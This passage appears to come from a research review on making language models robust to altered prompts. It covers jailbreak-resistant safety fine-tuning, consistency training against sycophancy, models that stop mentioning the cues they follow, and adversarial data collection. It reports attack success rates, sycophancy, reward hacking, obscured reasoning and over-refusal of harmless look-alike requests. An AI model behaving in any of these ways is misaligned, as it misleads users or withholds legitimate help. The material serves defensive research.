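| Safety data used in training | Plain harmful requests | WildJailbreak disguises | Other disguises | Harmless look-alikes refused |
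|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| All four parts | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |
| Plain parts only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Disguised parts only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| Harmful parts only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |
| Disguised harmful part only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 44.3% | 54.8% |

Training on plain requests reduced attack success on disguised ones only from 71% to 57.5%, and a model trained only on disguised prompts still answered about a fifth of the plain harmful requests. After training on all four parts of the data, attack success was 1.7% on new WildJailbreak prompts and 14% on the scripts from elsewhere, down from 66%. A developer who tested only on WildJailbreak's prompts would therefore have overestimated how well the model resists other attacks.

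Leaving out the harmless parts raised refusals of look-alikes to more than half, as expected. More surprisingly, it also made the other disguises succeed more often, with rates rising from 14.0% to 36.7% in one comparison and from 16.0% to 44.3% in another. The likely reason is the same as for the Sokoban results. If every elaborate prompt in training is harmful, a model can lower its loss by refusing prompts written in that style. Once harmless prompts share the style, the model has to rely on what the prompt asks for, which is more likely to stay the same under a new disguise. The paper reports only one model per mixture, so small differences are weak evidence, but these differences are large.

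The threshold formula supports this reading. For WildJailbreak's own disguised prompts, $d$ was 1.9 without safety data, 2.8 with the harmful parts alone, and 4.3 with all four parts, so the model trained on all four was much better at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones. These values are rough because the test included only 250 harmless look-alikes.

Adding 2,000 WildJailbreak examples to 150,000 general ones helped considerably, but it took up to 60,000 WildJailbreak examples for the model to respond appropriately more than 95% of the time.

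### Choosing the prompts that a model fails on

A given model may already refuse many of WildJailbreak's disguised harmful prompts. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, researchers at the University of Michigan kept only the prompts that the model they planned to train sometimes answered harmfully. To find them, they took 5,000 of the disguised prompts and sampled 64 answers to each from that model. Three safety classifiers labelled every answer, and a prompt's difficulty score was the share of its answers that at least two classifiers labelled harmful.

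For Llama 3 8B, 2,607 prompts never produced a harmful answer and 5 always did. The other 2,388 produced both harmful answers to correct and safe answers to train on, so the researchers paired each prompt with one of the model's own safe answers, picked at random, and didn't have to write refusals. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) selects data in a related way, keeping cases where the model refuses the plain request but answers the disguised one.

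The researchers then compared training on the hardest half of these 2,388 prompts with training on a random half. The model could learn little from the easier half, because 76% of those prompts had produced at most three harmful answers out of 64. Two further runs used the same harmful prompts, alternated with an equal number of harmless look-alikes paired with compliant answers from the model. The researchers repeated everything with the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. The table shows results on WildJailbreak's test prompts, refusals of ordinary harmless requests from another collection, and $d$ calculated from the attack success and look-alike columns.

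| Model and training | Attack success | Look-alikes refused | Ordinary requests refused | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, original | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% | 2.0 |
| 8B, hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% | 1.0 |
| 8B, random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% | 1.1 |
| 8B, hardest half and look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% | 1.7 |
| 8B, random half and look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% | 1.9 |
| 3B, original | 20.1% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 1.9 |
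| 3B, hardest half | 1.1% | 90.0% | 55.1% | 1.0 |
| 3B, random half | 0.9% | 91.4% | 43.5% | 1.0 |
| 3B, hardest half and look-alikes | 3.4% | 66.2% | 19.0% | 1.4 |
| 3B, random half and look-alikes | 6.8% | 52.4% | 13.7% | 1.4 |

As noted earlier, training the 8B model on harmful prompts alone cut attack success but made it refuse many harmless prompts. The side effect was larger in the 3B model, which refused 90–94% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones across two test sets. Adding such look-alikes to the training data lowered the two models' refusal rates on them from 74–94% to 30–72%, but these rates were still well above those before fine-tuning, and attack success rose by 2–6 points.

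By the threshold formula, none of these runs made the models better at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones. Training on harmful prompts alone roughly halved $d$, and adding harmless look-alikes at best restored it. Attacks therefore seem to have succeeded less often because the models refused more readily overall. *WildTeaming at Scale* got a much better result from the same source of prompts, but it used about 40 times as many examples of each type and started with a model that had no earlier refusal training for the fine-tuning to disrupt.

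When the training data included look-alikes, training on the hardest half of the prompts instead of a random half lowered attack success by 2.8 to 3.4 points but raised refusals of look-alikes by 11 to 19 points. Since $d$ was no higher with hard prompts, a developer might get a similar result by choosing random prompts and using fewer look-alikes, though nobody tested that. Without look-alikes in training, attack success was so low that the choice of prompts hardly mattered.

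The comparison also can't show what adversarial selection adds to training on unselected disguised requests. Both halves contain only prompts that the model sometimes failed on, and a random half shares about half of its prompts with the hardest half, so the comparison is between very difficult prompts and moderately difficult ones.

Training with look-alikes made the 3B model more resistant to disguised harmful prompts from a second collection, but almost none of the benefit carried over for the 8B model. Attack success on the 3B model fell from 6.5% to 1.8% with hard prompts and 3.8% with random ones. On the 8B model, it went from 3.2% to 2.9% with hard prompts and 4.4% with random ones.

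Fine-tuning changed attack success even in the control runs, which trained only on ordinary harmless requests. On the 8B model, attack success with clearly harmful requests rose from 1.1% to 6.8% in the control, whereas it stayed at or near zero in runs that included harmful prompts. On the 3B model, the control lowered attack success on WildJailbreak from 20.1% to 11.8%. A good part of the 3B model's improvement may therefore not come from adversarial data.

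### Training on some disguises and testing on others

Attackers can invent new disguises for harmful requests, so developers most need to know how a model handles kinds that were absent from its training. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes reasoning models trained to refuse plainly worded harmful requests. After this training, past-tense questions and two other simple attacks succeeded much less often, although the training data contained no such prompts. WildJailbreak's more varied disguises remained a problem, and training on a larger set of safety examples gave similar results. The paper concludes that training needs adversarial prompts as well as plain ones.

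In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to summarise the answer it would give, check the summary against a safety policy, and only then reply or refuse. They reason that disguising a request hides its intent in the prompt, but the intent tends to reappear in the answer. They built about 80,000 examples from WildJailbreak and three other methods of disguising requests.

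They compared this with ordinary fine-tuning on WildJailbreak, which has three times as many examples. The table gives attack success on Llama 3.1 8B, as judged by a safety classifier.

| Attack | In the 80,000 examples? | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning on WildJailbreak | Answer, then check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated rewriting guided by the model's replies | Yes | 74% | 67% | 30% |
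| The same idea with a branching search | No | 58% | 40% | 15% |
| Rewriting inside another scenario | No | 34% | 32% | 12% |
| Nested fiction | No | 48% | 2% | 1% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on WildJailbreak stopped almost all attacks that used nested fiction, but had little effect on those that rewrote the request inside another scenario. WildJailbreak covers a very wide range of tactics, so the number of tactics in a training set is a poor guide to which new attacks fine-tuning on it will stop.

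Checking a draft answer worked better than ordinary fine-tuning against every attack in the table. Part of the gain came from the format, because a version trained on only 63,000 WildJailbreak prompts still beat ordinary fine-tuning on all 262,000 prompts. Adding the three other methods of disguise improved protection against the branching search and the scenario rewriting, neither of which was in the training data. This is some of the most direct evidence that training on varied disguises helps protect against new ones. However, the branching search is close to a method that was in the data, so it is only a modest test of generalisation.

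Over-refusal averaged 5.0% across three tests, compared with 6.7% for the original model and 7.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. Average scores on maths, coding and general knowledge fell slightly, from 61.9% to 59.8%. A version trained with reinforcement learning cut the branching search's success rate to 0.3% and over-refusal to 3.2%. The classifier that scored these answers had also supplied part of the reward, but two other judges gave similar results.

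*Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning* (2025) also reports that training a model to reason about safety before answering protects it against unseen attacks, which succeeded at a rate near zero. The o1 results show that reasoning does not guarantee a refusal, since the model sometimes answered a past-tense question even when its reasoning included a warning that the question might be harmful.

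However, a recent result suggests that disguised training prompts may not be needed. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that selects some of a model's attention heads, the components that pass information between words, and adjusts their strength. The defence rejected 96.4% of attacks on average when its training used only plain harmful requests, and 96.6% when the training also included human-written disguises and machine-optimised strings. Over-refusal was about 10% in both cases.

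In *WildTeaming at Scale*, by contrast, a model trained on plain requests still failed on 57.5% of disguised ones. The difference may arise because adjusting existing components leaves few ways to learn particular wordings, so training mostly strengthens the model's existing refusal response. The averages also combine familiar and unfamiliar attacks, so they could hide a weakness against one of them.

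## Training a model to behave the same way across altered prompts

Most of the methods described so far need someone to supply a correct answer for each reworded prompt, but consistency training takes the answer from the model itself. A developer records how the model responds to a clean prompt, then trains it to respond the same way when the prompt is altered. If the model already handles clean prompts well, it should learn to handle altered ones equally well.

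Like many of the alterations in the tests of Laya, most of those below add misleading text to a request instead of rewording it.

### Matching outputs or activations

In the sum about John's fruit, the clean prompt is $x$, and the altered prompt $x'$ adds a sentence in which the user guesses that the total is 26 dollars. A model might answer 22 dollars to $x$ but agree with the user's 26 on $x'$. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means going along with a user's opinion whether or not it is right.

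Bias-augmented consistency training, from Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, matches outputs. The developer saves the model's answer $y$ to the clean prompt, including its working (12 dollars for apples, 10 for oranges, 22 in total). Ordinary supervised fine-tuning then teaches the model to write that text after the altered prompt, with the loss

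$$-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x'),\qquad y\sim\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x),$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the parameters before training. Since the target comes from the original model, it stays fixed. If both answers could move, the model might reach perfect agreement by answering "22" to everything. To prevent such trivial solutions, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend combining any measure of agreement with an ordinary training loss or a penalty for drifting from a reference model.

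Activation consistency training, introduced in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, matches hidden states instead. Write $h_{\theta,t,l}(x)$ for the hidden state at layer $l$ and token $t$ (a word or piece of a word). The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left[\lVert h_{\theta,t,l}(x')-h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x)\rVert^2\right],$$

averaged over all layers and over the stretch of text with which both prompts end. If the user's guess comes before the sum, this stretch includes the whole sum, and the model learns to process it as if the guess weren't there. If the guess comes last, the prompts share little more than a closing marker. The method uses no answers at all, and unlike latent adversarial paraphrasing it doesn't search for difficult hidden states.

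Before training, the researchers tested whether matching hidden states could help. They copied the clean prompt's hidden states into a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model while it read the altered prompt. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. When they copied the hidden states of only one layer, it did so 65% of the time.

### From one cue to others

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on about 10,000 multiple-choice prompts in which the user suggests an answer. They picked the suggested answer at random, so it was sometimes right and the model had no reason to learn to contradict the user. They mixed in 10,000 ordinary instructions to preserve the model's other abilities. They also trained a control model on prompts without suggestions, paired with its own answers to those prompts.

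They then tested the models on new sets of questions, using the training cue and eight others. The table shows how many percentage points more often a model gave a particular wrong answer when a cue pointed to it. For the "Are you sure?" and option-order cues, it shows how often the model changed its answer.

| Cue | Original | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
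| Earlier example with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Black square next to an option | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of two options | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of all eight held-out cues | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The average fell by 16 points on the held-out cues, and the control accounts for 5 of those points. The remaining 11 are good evidence that the training carried over to new kinds of cue, though the gain varied widely. The effect of option order may have been hard to reduce because the prompt contains no misleading text that the model could learn to ignore.

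Chua and colleagues had GPT-4 write 64 paraphrases of the user's suggestion. Training with these paraphrases reduced the average effect of the held-out cues to 63% of its original size, compared with 80% when training used a single wording.

However, training the model to disregard hints didn't make it more consistent when the question itself was reworded, so handling unfamiliar wording seems to be a different skill. Chua and colleagues wrote ten paraphrases of each of 600 questions and measured the variation in the answers as entropy, which is zero when all ten agree. Entropy was 1.01 bits for the original model and 1.10 for both the trained model and the control. GPT-4 scored 0.76, so there was room to improve.

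Training models directly to agree across rewordings has also had mixed results. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, added a term to the ordinary loss that penalised differences between a model's output probabilities under different templates. This gave two Llama models more consistent outputs than any other method tested on new questions in familiar templates, but the advantage disappeared with new templates and new tasks.

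The penalty gave the best accuracy and robustness of any method on Llama 3.1 8B, but on two Qwen models it did worse than training on one fixed template. Simply shuffling all the templates together gave the highest accuracy on three of the four models. Sadrieh tuned the penalty's weight on only one model, so tuning it for the others might improve their results.

### Sycophancy in newer models

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* compares the two methods on four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning mode off. The sycophancy training used questions in which the user prefers a wrong answer, and the test used new questions from MMLU with the same kind of cue.

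The study included two baselines. One was fine-tuning on answers from an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The other was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Here the better answer was the model's response to the clean prompt, and the worse one was its response to the altered prompt. The table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong answer.

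| Model | Original | Older model's answers | DPO | Matching outputs | Matching activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.8% | 72.0% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 70.3% | 71.9% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 64.0% | 66.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 73.0% | 72.5% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 81.4% | 73.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

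The two consistency methods did about equally well, and both clearly beat the baselines on the three larger Gemma models. Gemini was already fairly resistant and gained little. Matching activations did not distinguishably improve its resistance, and it lowered accuracy on unaltered MMLU questions from 90.3% to 87.8%.

The researchers also argue that consistency training avoids stale data because it generates fresh answers from the current model. Saved answers can be outdated because the developer's rules have changed or because a weaker model wrote them. When Gemini trained on GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers, its accuracy on unaltered questions fell to 66.4%, compared with 89.1% after training on its own answers.

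That is strong evidence against using answers from a much weaker model. It is less informative about answers from a slightly older model, which the researchers used as a baseline in their experiments on hostile prompts.

### Hostile prompts

The researchers added role play, extra strings and other disguises to harmful requests. They kept only the disguises that worked, as described earlier, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose results are below, the older answers came from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers deliberately chose harmless prompts that looked harmful.

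| Training | Attack success, ClearHarm | Attack success, WildGuardTest | Harmless answered, XSTest | Harmless answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Older model's answers | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| Matching outputs | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Matching activations | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |

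Training Gemini to match its outputs across altered prompts almost eliminated successful attacks on ClearHarm, but the model also refused many more harmless prompts. The balance between safety and helpfulness was better on Gemma 3 27B, where attack success on ClearHarm fell from 76.4% to 11.0%. Gemma still answered 93.0% of XSTest prompts, the same share as before, but the share of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts it answered fell from 97.1% to 89.4%.

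With the threshold formula from the previous section, averaging the two tests of each type gives Gemini a $d$ of about 1.4 before training and 1.5 after matching activations. The other three methods all reach 2.2 to 2.3. These three methods therefore made Gemini better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, and differ mainly in how readily the model refuses. The values are rough because there were only 191 harmless prompts, but they give little reason to think that Gemini's own answers were better training data than its predecessor's.

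The tests mixed types of disguised prompts seen in training with new types, and the results combine the two, so it is unclear how well the training worked on the new types. The training data also contained no harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Adding them would probably have reduced over-refusal.

Matching outputs and matching activations change a model in different ways. In a sycophancy experiment on Gemma 3 4B, matching outputs pushed the hidden states for clean and altered prompts further apart, while matching activations barely reduced the output loss. Combining the two methods on Gemini gave nearly the same results on hostile prompts as matching outputs alone.

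### When models stop mentioning a cue

When a prompt includes the user's guess, a model that reasons before answering may write that it is relying on that guess. This is useful to anyone checking its reasoning, but training the model to match the answer to the same prompt without the guess discourages it. That answer can't mention a guess that wasn't in the prompt, so any mention raises the loss, even when it accurately explains the model's choice.

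Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, tested whether this happens in practice. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B on one cue, an argument for a wrong answer that the user says someone else wrote. They then tested that cue and five others:

- a suggestion from the user
- an irrelevant fact about one option
- a wrong answer inserted as the model's own earlier reply
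- worked examples with wrong answers
- a black square that marks the right option in the examples but a wrong one in the final question

The training questions came from two fairly easy datasets. The test questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark on which both models answered at most about a quarter of the questions correctly. Imran and colleagues counted how often adding a cue switched a model's answer to the option the cue suggested.

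Matching outputs greatly reduced switching on the training cue in both models. It also reduced average switching on the five held-out cues for Llama, but not for GPT-OSS, mainly because GPT-OSS became more likely to stick with a wrong answer inserted as its own earlier reply. This was the only cue that involved more than one turn of conversation.

Among the answers that switched, both models mentioned the cue much less often after training, including for held-out cues. Mentions stayed close to their original level in a control that matched two copies of the clean prompt, so ordinary fine-tuning wasn't responsible.

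Some of this drop could come from how the researchers measured it. A model that is mostly guessing will sometimes switch to the favoured option by chance, without mentioning the cue. If training removes many of the switches the cue actually causes, chance switches make up more of what remains, and the rate of mentions falls. But this can't easily explain the whole drop, because another method reduced Llama's switching on held-out cues by about as much without a significant fall in mentions.

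Chua and colleagues had less opportunity to see this problem because, even before training, GPT-3.5 mentioned the user's suggestion in only 4% of the responses where it went along with it. This fell to 0% after training. The drop could be larger in a model that mentions such suggestions more often.

### Matching rates instead of whole answers

The other method is rate matching consistency training, which Imran and colleagues designed to avoid this pressure. It uses reinforcement learning to match how often a model does one particular thing, such as choosing the option that a cue favours. Let $T(y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ does this and 0 otherwise. The developer samples many answers to each prompt and calculates the rate for the altered prompt, $p$, and for the clean prompt, $p_{\text{ref}}$. Each answer to the altered prompt then receives the reward

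$$r(y)=-(p-p_{\text{ref}})\,(T(y)-p).$$

Suppose a model chooses the favoured option in 40% of its answers with the cue and 5% without it. An answer that chooses this option gets a reward of $-0.35\times0.60=-0.21$, and any other answer gets $-0.35\times(-0.40)=+0.14$. Training therefore makes the favoured option less likely. The rewards shrink as the two rates approach each other, and change sign if the model chooses the option less often with the cue than without it.

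The formula comes from trying to minimise $\frac{1}{2}(p-p_{\text{ref}})^2$. With $p_{\text{ref}}$ held fixed, the gradient of this quantity is

$$(p-p_{\text{ref}})\,\mathbb{E}\left[(T(y)-p)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x')\right].$$

Reinforcement learning moves the parameters along the average of $r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x')$, so with this reward each step reduces the gap. Estimating $p$ from $N$ samples adds an error proportional to $1/N$.

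The reward does not depend on the reasoning, so it does not directly penalise a model for mentioning the cue. But if answers that mention the cue nearly always follow it, training the model not to follow the cue will indirectly make mentions rarer too.

On the training cue, rate matching reduced switching less than matching outputs did. On the held-out cues, it did as well as matching outputs for Llama and better for GPT-OSS, where it lowered average switching. It didn't significantly reduce mentions of any held-out cue in either model. GPT-OSS mentioned the training cue less often, perhaps because of the indirect penalty.

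The method needs few questions but a lot of computation. Imran and colleagues used 64 questions and sampled 128 answers to the clean version of each and 128 to the altered version, or 16,384 in total. For matching outputs, they used 2,048 questions with one answer each, plus 2,048 ordinary instructions. In their tuning experiments, matching outputs had a significant effect only with at least 2,000 questions.

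This is promising evidence for a narrow problem. The experiments tested two fairly small models on multiple-choice questions. Imran and colleagues also counted indirect references to a cue as mentions, so someone who didn't know what to look for would probably notice fewer.

### Why agreement is not correctness

With consistency training, a model's behaviour on altered prompts can only become as good as its behaviour on clean ones. If a model misbehaves on a share $c$ of clean prompts and a share $w$ of altered ones, perfect consistency changes the share of altered prompts on which it misbehaves from $w$ to $c$. This helps when $c$ is smaller than $w$ and does harm when it is larger. The experiments on hostile prompts avoided this problem by keeping only requests that the model refused in their plain form.

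In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) studied models without that safeguard. They fine-tuned open models to misbehave in one of four ways, then applied consistency training. The table shows the average change in misbehaviour, in percentage points, for models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Each figure covers 20 runs.

| Behaviour trained in beforehand | Matching outputs | Matching activations |
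|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour after training on narrow bad advice) | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Relying on a misleading pattern in the data | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 | +18.8 |

Sycophancy rose in 18 of the 20 runs that matched activations. It is less certain that matching outputs raises sycophancy, since 35% of the output-matching runs improved.

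Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens behaviour that is already stable and weakens behaviour that varies. Their sycophantic models tended to repeat one template of validation and praise, while the reward-hacking models used many different tricks. They also point out that the sycophantic models often misbehaved on clean prompts. This would explain why their results differ from those for Gemma and Gemini, whose answers to clean prompts were usually sound.

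The risk may be smaller for finished chat models. In Africa and Mani's comparison of Llama models, consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in versions without instruction tuning, but barely changed it in the instruction-tuned versions.

They also tested five other methods, which train a model on its own answers after selecting or revising them. Simply training on the model's own most likely answers also reduced reward hacking without increasing sycophancy, so some of the benefits of those five methods may come from ordinary fine-tuning rather than consistency. As a side effect, the average score for harmful compliance on a separate test of harmful requests rose from 0.003 to 0.113.

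Even when the clean behaviour is good, it may be wrong for a different kind of prompt. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 27B to stay calm when a user repeatedly rejects its answers. Its frustration score fell from 4.50 to 0.54 on a ten-point scale, but attack success on ClearHarm rose from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues think the model learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to someone pressing for dangerous instructions. Some transfer was helpful, as training the same model on hostile prompts cut its sycophancy by more than half, although it didn't reduce attack success on ClearHarm.

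Like training only on rephrasings, this training may teach a model to ignore information it should use. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) describes this limitation in its title. Chua and colleagues found a sign of it when accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0% on tasks that require a model to repeat a user's mistakes.

The remedy suggested earlier, adding similar prompts with different right answers, might help here too. Pres and colleagues write the general rule as

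$$f(g(x))=g'(f(x)),$$

where $f$ is the model's answer, $g$ changes the prompt and $g'$ is the matching change in the answer. If $g$ adds an irrelevant guess to John's sum, $g'$ leaves the answer at 22 dollars. If $g$ doubles both prices, $g'$ doubles the answer to 44.

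## Training against people or programs that search for failures

Most of the developers described so far chose their altered prompts before training began. A fixed set becomes less useful as the model learns from it. For example, a developer might train a model on 500 "Suppose" versions of John's fruit bill and similar sums. Once the model handles the first 50, it learns little from the other 450, and none of them covers the version written as programming variables. Someone searching for failures of the current model would soon stop trying "Suppose" versions and might find the programming version instead.

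Researchers call such a searcher an adversary. Training against one goes in rounds:

1. The developer trains a model on an initial dataset.
2. The adversary, a person or a program, tries inputs on the model and keeps those it gets wrong.
3. Someone checks that each kept input has the right label.
4. The developer adds the confirmed failures to the old data and trains again.
5. The adversary attacks the new model.

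If $\theta_t$ is the model after round $t$ and $F(\theta_t)$ is the set of confirmed failures that the adversary finds in it, then

$$D_{t+1}=D_t\cup F(\theta_t),\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\text{train}(D_{t+1}).$$

Training against an adversary is a practical approximation to the worst-case objective. However many rounds of searching and training there are, the data will not include kinds of failure that the adversary never tries. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* looked for a model's failures once and trained on them, which amounts to a single round.

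Many of the adversaries below write new problems or add text to a prompt rather than rewording it. The results are still relevant to whether fixing the failures they find also fixes others.

### A distracting sentence

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, studied programs that answer a question by picking words out of a paragraph. In one example, the question was which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the correct answer in the paragraph was John Elway. When Jia and Liang added a sentence to the end about a quarterback called Jeff Dean in an invented "Champ Bowl", one program changed its answer to Jeff Dean. Across 16 programs, adding sentences like this lowered the average score, which measures word overlap with the right answer, from 75% to 36%.

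They then retrained one program on paragraphs with such sentences added. They generated the sentences by rule because searching for the most damaging sentence for every training example would have taken too many resources.

| Test paragraphs | Trained on original data | Distracting sentences added |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| Distracting sentence at the end | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| Distracting sentence at the start, with different fake answers | 34.3 | 39.2 |

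Training raised the program's score by 36 points on the familiar form and by only 5 on the modified one. Jia and Liang think the program had learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers. They changed both the sentence's position and the fake answers at once, so the result doesn't show which mattered more.

### Three rounds with people

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) had online workers find a model's failures, trained a new model on them, and repeated the process. The task was natural language inference, in which the model reads a passage and decides whether a statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Workers wrote statements for the model to misjudge and saw its probabilities after each attempt. Other workers checked the attempts that succeeded.

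Confirmed failures fell from 18.3% of statements in the first round to 8.1% in the second and 8.6% in the third, which added new types of text. The third-round figure was 6.9% on Wikipedia passages, the only type used in the earlier rounds. But after round one, Nie and colleagues also replaced BERT with the stronger RoBERTa and raised the limit on attempts from five to ten. The number of attempts can affect the error rate, as with repeated attacks, so the fall doesn't measure the effect of training alone.

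BERT's own scores are more informative, because the later rounds targeted RoBERTa. Each test set below contains only confirmed failures from one round, and guessing would score about 33%.

| Data used to train BERT | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| Plus round 1 | 44.2% | 32.6% | 29.3% |
| Plus rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% |
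| Plus rounds 1 to 3 | 57.2% | 49.0% | 46.1% |

That model scores zero on the first test because the test consists of its own failures. Training on data from each round helped a lot with failures from the same round but very little with later ones. The first round's data added less than 4 points on the second test and half a point on the third.

A control experiment rules out the larger amount of training data as the main explanation. When Nie and colleagues replaced some of RoBERTa's ordinary training examples with an equal number from the adversarial rounds, its scores on the three kinds of failure rose by 15 to 28 points. Its accuracy on ordinary test sets changed by at most half a point.

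The gains were uneven across separate tests of particular skills. Adding the adversarial data raised RoBERTa's accuracy on numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%, but its accuracy on negation only from 61.9% to 62.2%. The model seems to have improved most on the skills the workers had targeted most. Numbers had featured in 38% of the first-round failures that Nie and colleagues analysed and 32% of the second-round ones.

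### Difficult failures and varied ones

A worker who earns a bonus for fooling a model has a reason to repeat whatever works, so the resulting data may be difficult but narrow.

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested this with a randomised experiment in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They had 741 workers write questions about Wikipedia passages, some trying to fool a model and others working without one. They built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each, with the same number of questions per passage. The table shows how often BERT gave exactly the right answer after fine-tuning on each set. The first test comes from an earlier adversarial project, and the other three are ordinary question sets.

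| Training questions | Adversarial test | BioASQ | SQuAD | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those that fooled BERT | 11.0% | 23.5% | 42.6% | 16.1% |
| Random sample from workers trying to fool BERT | 12.4% | 30.3% | 51.9% | 24.7% |
| Ordinary questions | 9.1% | 35.1% | 56.4% | 28.6% |

Training on adversarial questions slightly improved results on the adversarial test but made them considerably worse elsewhere. Training on ordinary questions gave significantly better results on 9 of 12 outside question sets. More surprisingly, questions that had fooled BERT were worse training data than a random sample of the same workers' questions, even on the adversarial test.

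The workers' incentives may explain much of this. In validation sets of 1,130 questions each, 148 ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 in the random adversarial sample and 50 among those that fooled BERT. BERT probably answered questions about dates well, so workers asked fewer of them, and a model trained only on questions that fooled BERT saw few examples. Wrong labels may also have contributed, since other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions, and selecting the ones BERT got wrong raises the share with wrong labels. Adding 23,100 ordinary questions to each training set cut the three large gaps in the table by roughly a third.

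Nie and colleagues had found, by contrast, that confirmed failures were much better training data than unconfirmed examples, but they tested only on confirmed failures. A developer who mainly fears a determined adversary might accept their conclusion, but one who cares about ordinary use should worry about Kaushik and colleagues' result.

Kaushik and colleagues didn't retrain the model between rounds, which leaves open whether retraining over more rounds would do better. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds of the inference task on just ten passages. One group of workers had no model to fool, another faced a fixed model, and a third faced a model retrained after every round. The test set was about 980 statements that experts had written about the same passages without a model.

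For the first four rounds, ordinary data gave the best results. After 20 rounds, data from the retrained-model group was best, with 84.4% accuracy and 26% fewer errors than ordinary data, which implies about 79% accuracy for ordinary data. People scored 93.2%. Each example written against a model cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but Wallace and colleagues still considered the adversarial data better value.

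| Property of the collected statements | No model | Unchanging model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different two-word sequences | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Average similarity to the closest other statement | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Reading level | 4.9 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |

Workers facing an unchanging model wrote harder statements, but by the similarity measure these were no more varied than ordinary ones. When the model was retrained, workers wrote statements that were both harder and less alike. A likely reason is that a trick keeps earning bonuses against an unchanging model but stops working once the model has learned from it. This is the best evidence here that alternating search and retraining finds more varied failures than collecting a single batch.

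The benefit didn't extend beyond the ten passages, though. On two outside test sets, the models from all three groups scored about the same as the starting model, which was trained on none of the new data. Wallace and colleagues also had around 700 training examples per passage, which no developer could match across everything people ask a chatbot.

### Edits that change the answer

Training on near-identical prompts with different right answers should teach a model not to ignore wording. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) studied data in which people had made the smallest edit that changed the answer, without repeatedly searching for a model's failures. They found that this data has a coverage problem too, because the edits include only some of the wording changes that can change an answer.

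In one example, a passage describes a woman whose two children are eating pizza. An editor makes a true statement about the passage false by changing "eating" to "drinking". A model trained on such pairs may learn to check the verb and then miss an edit that changes "two" to "three".

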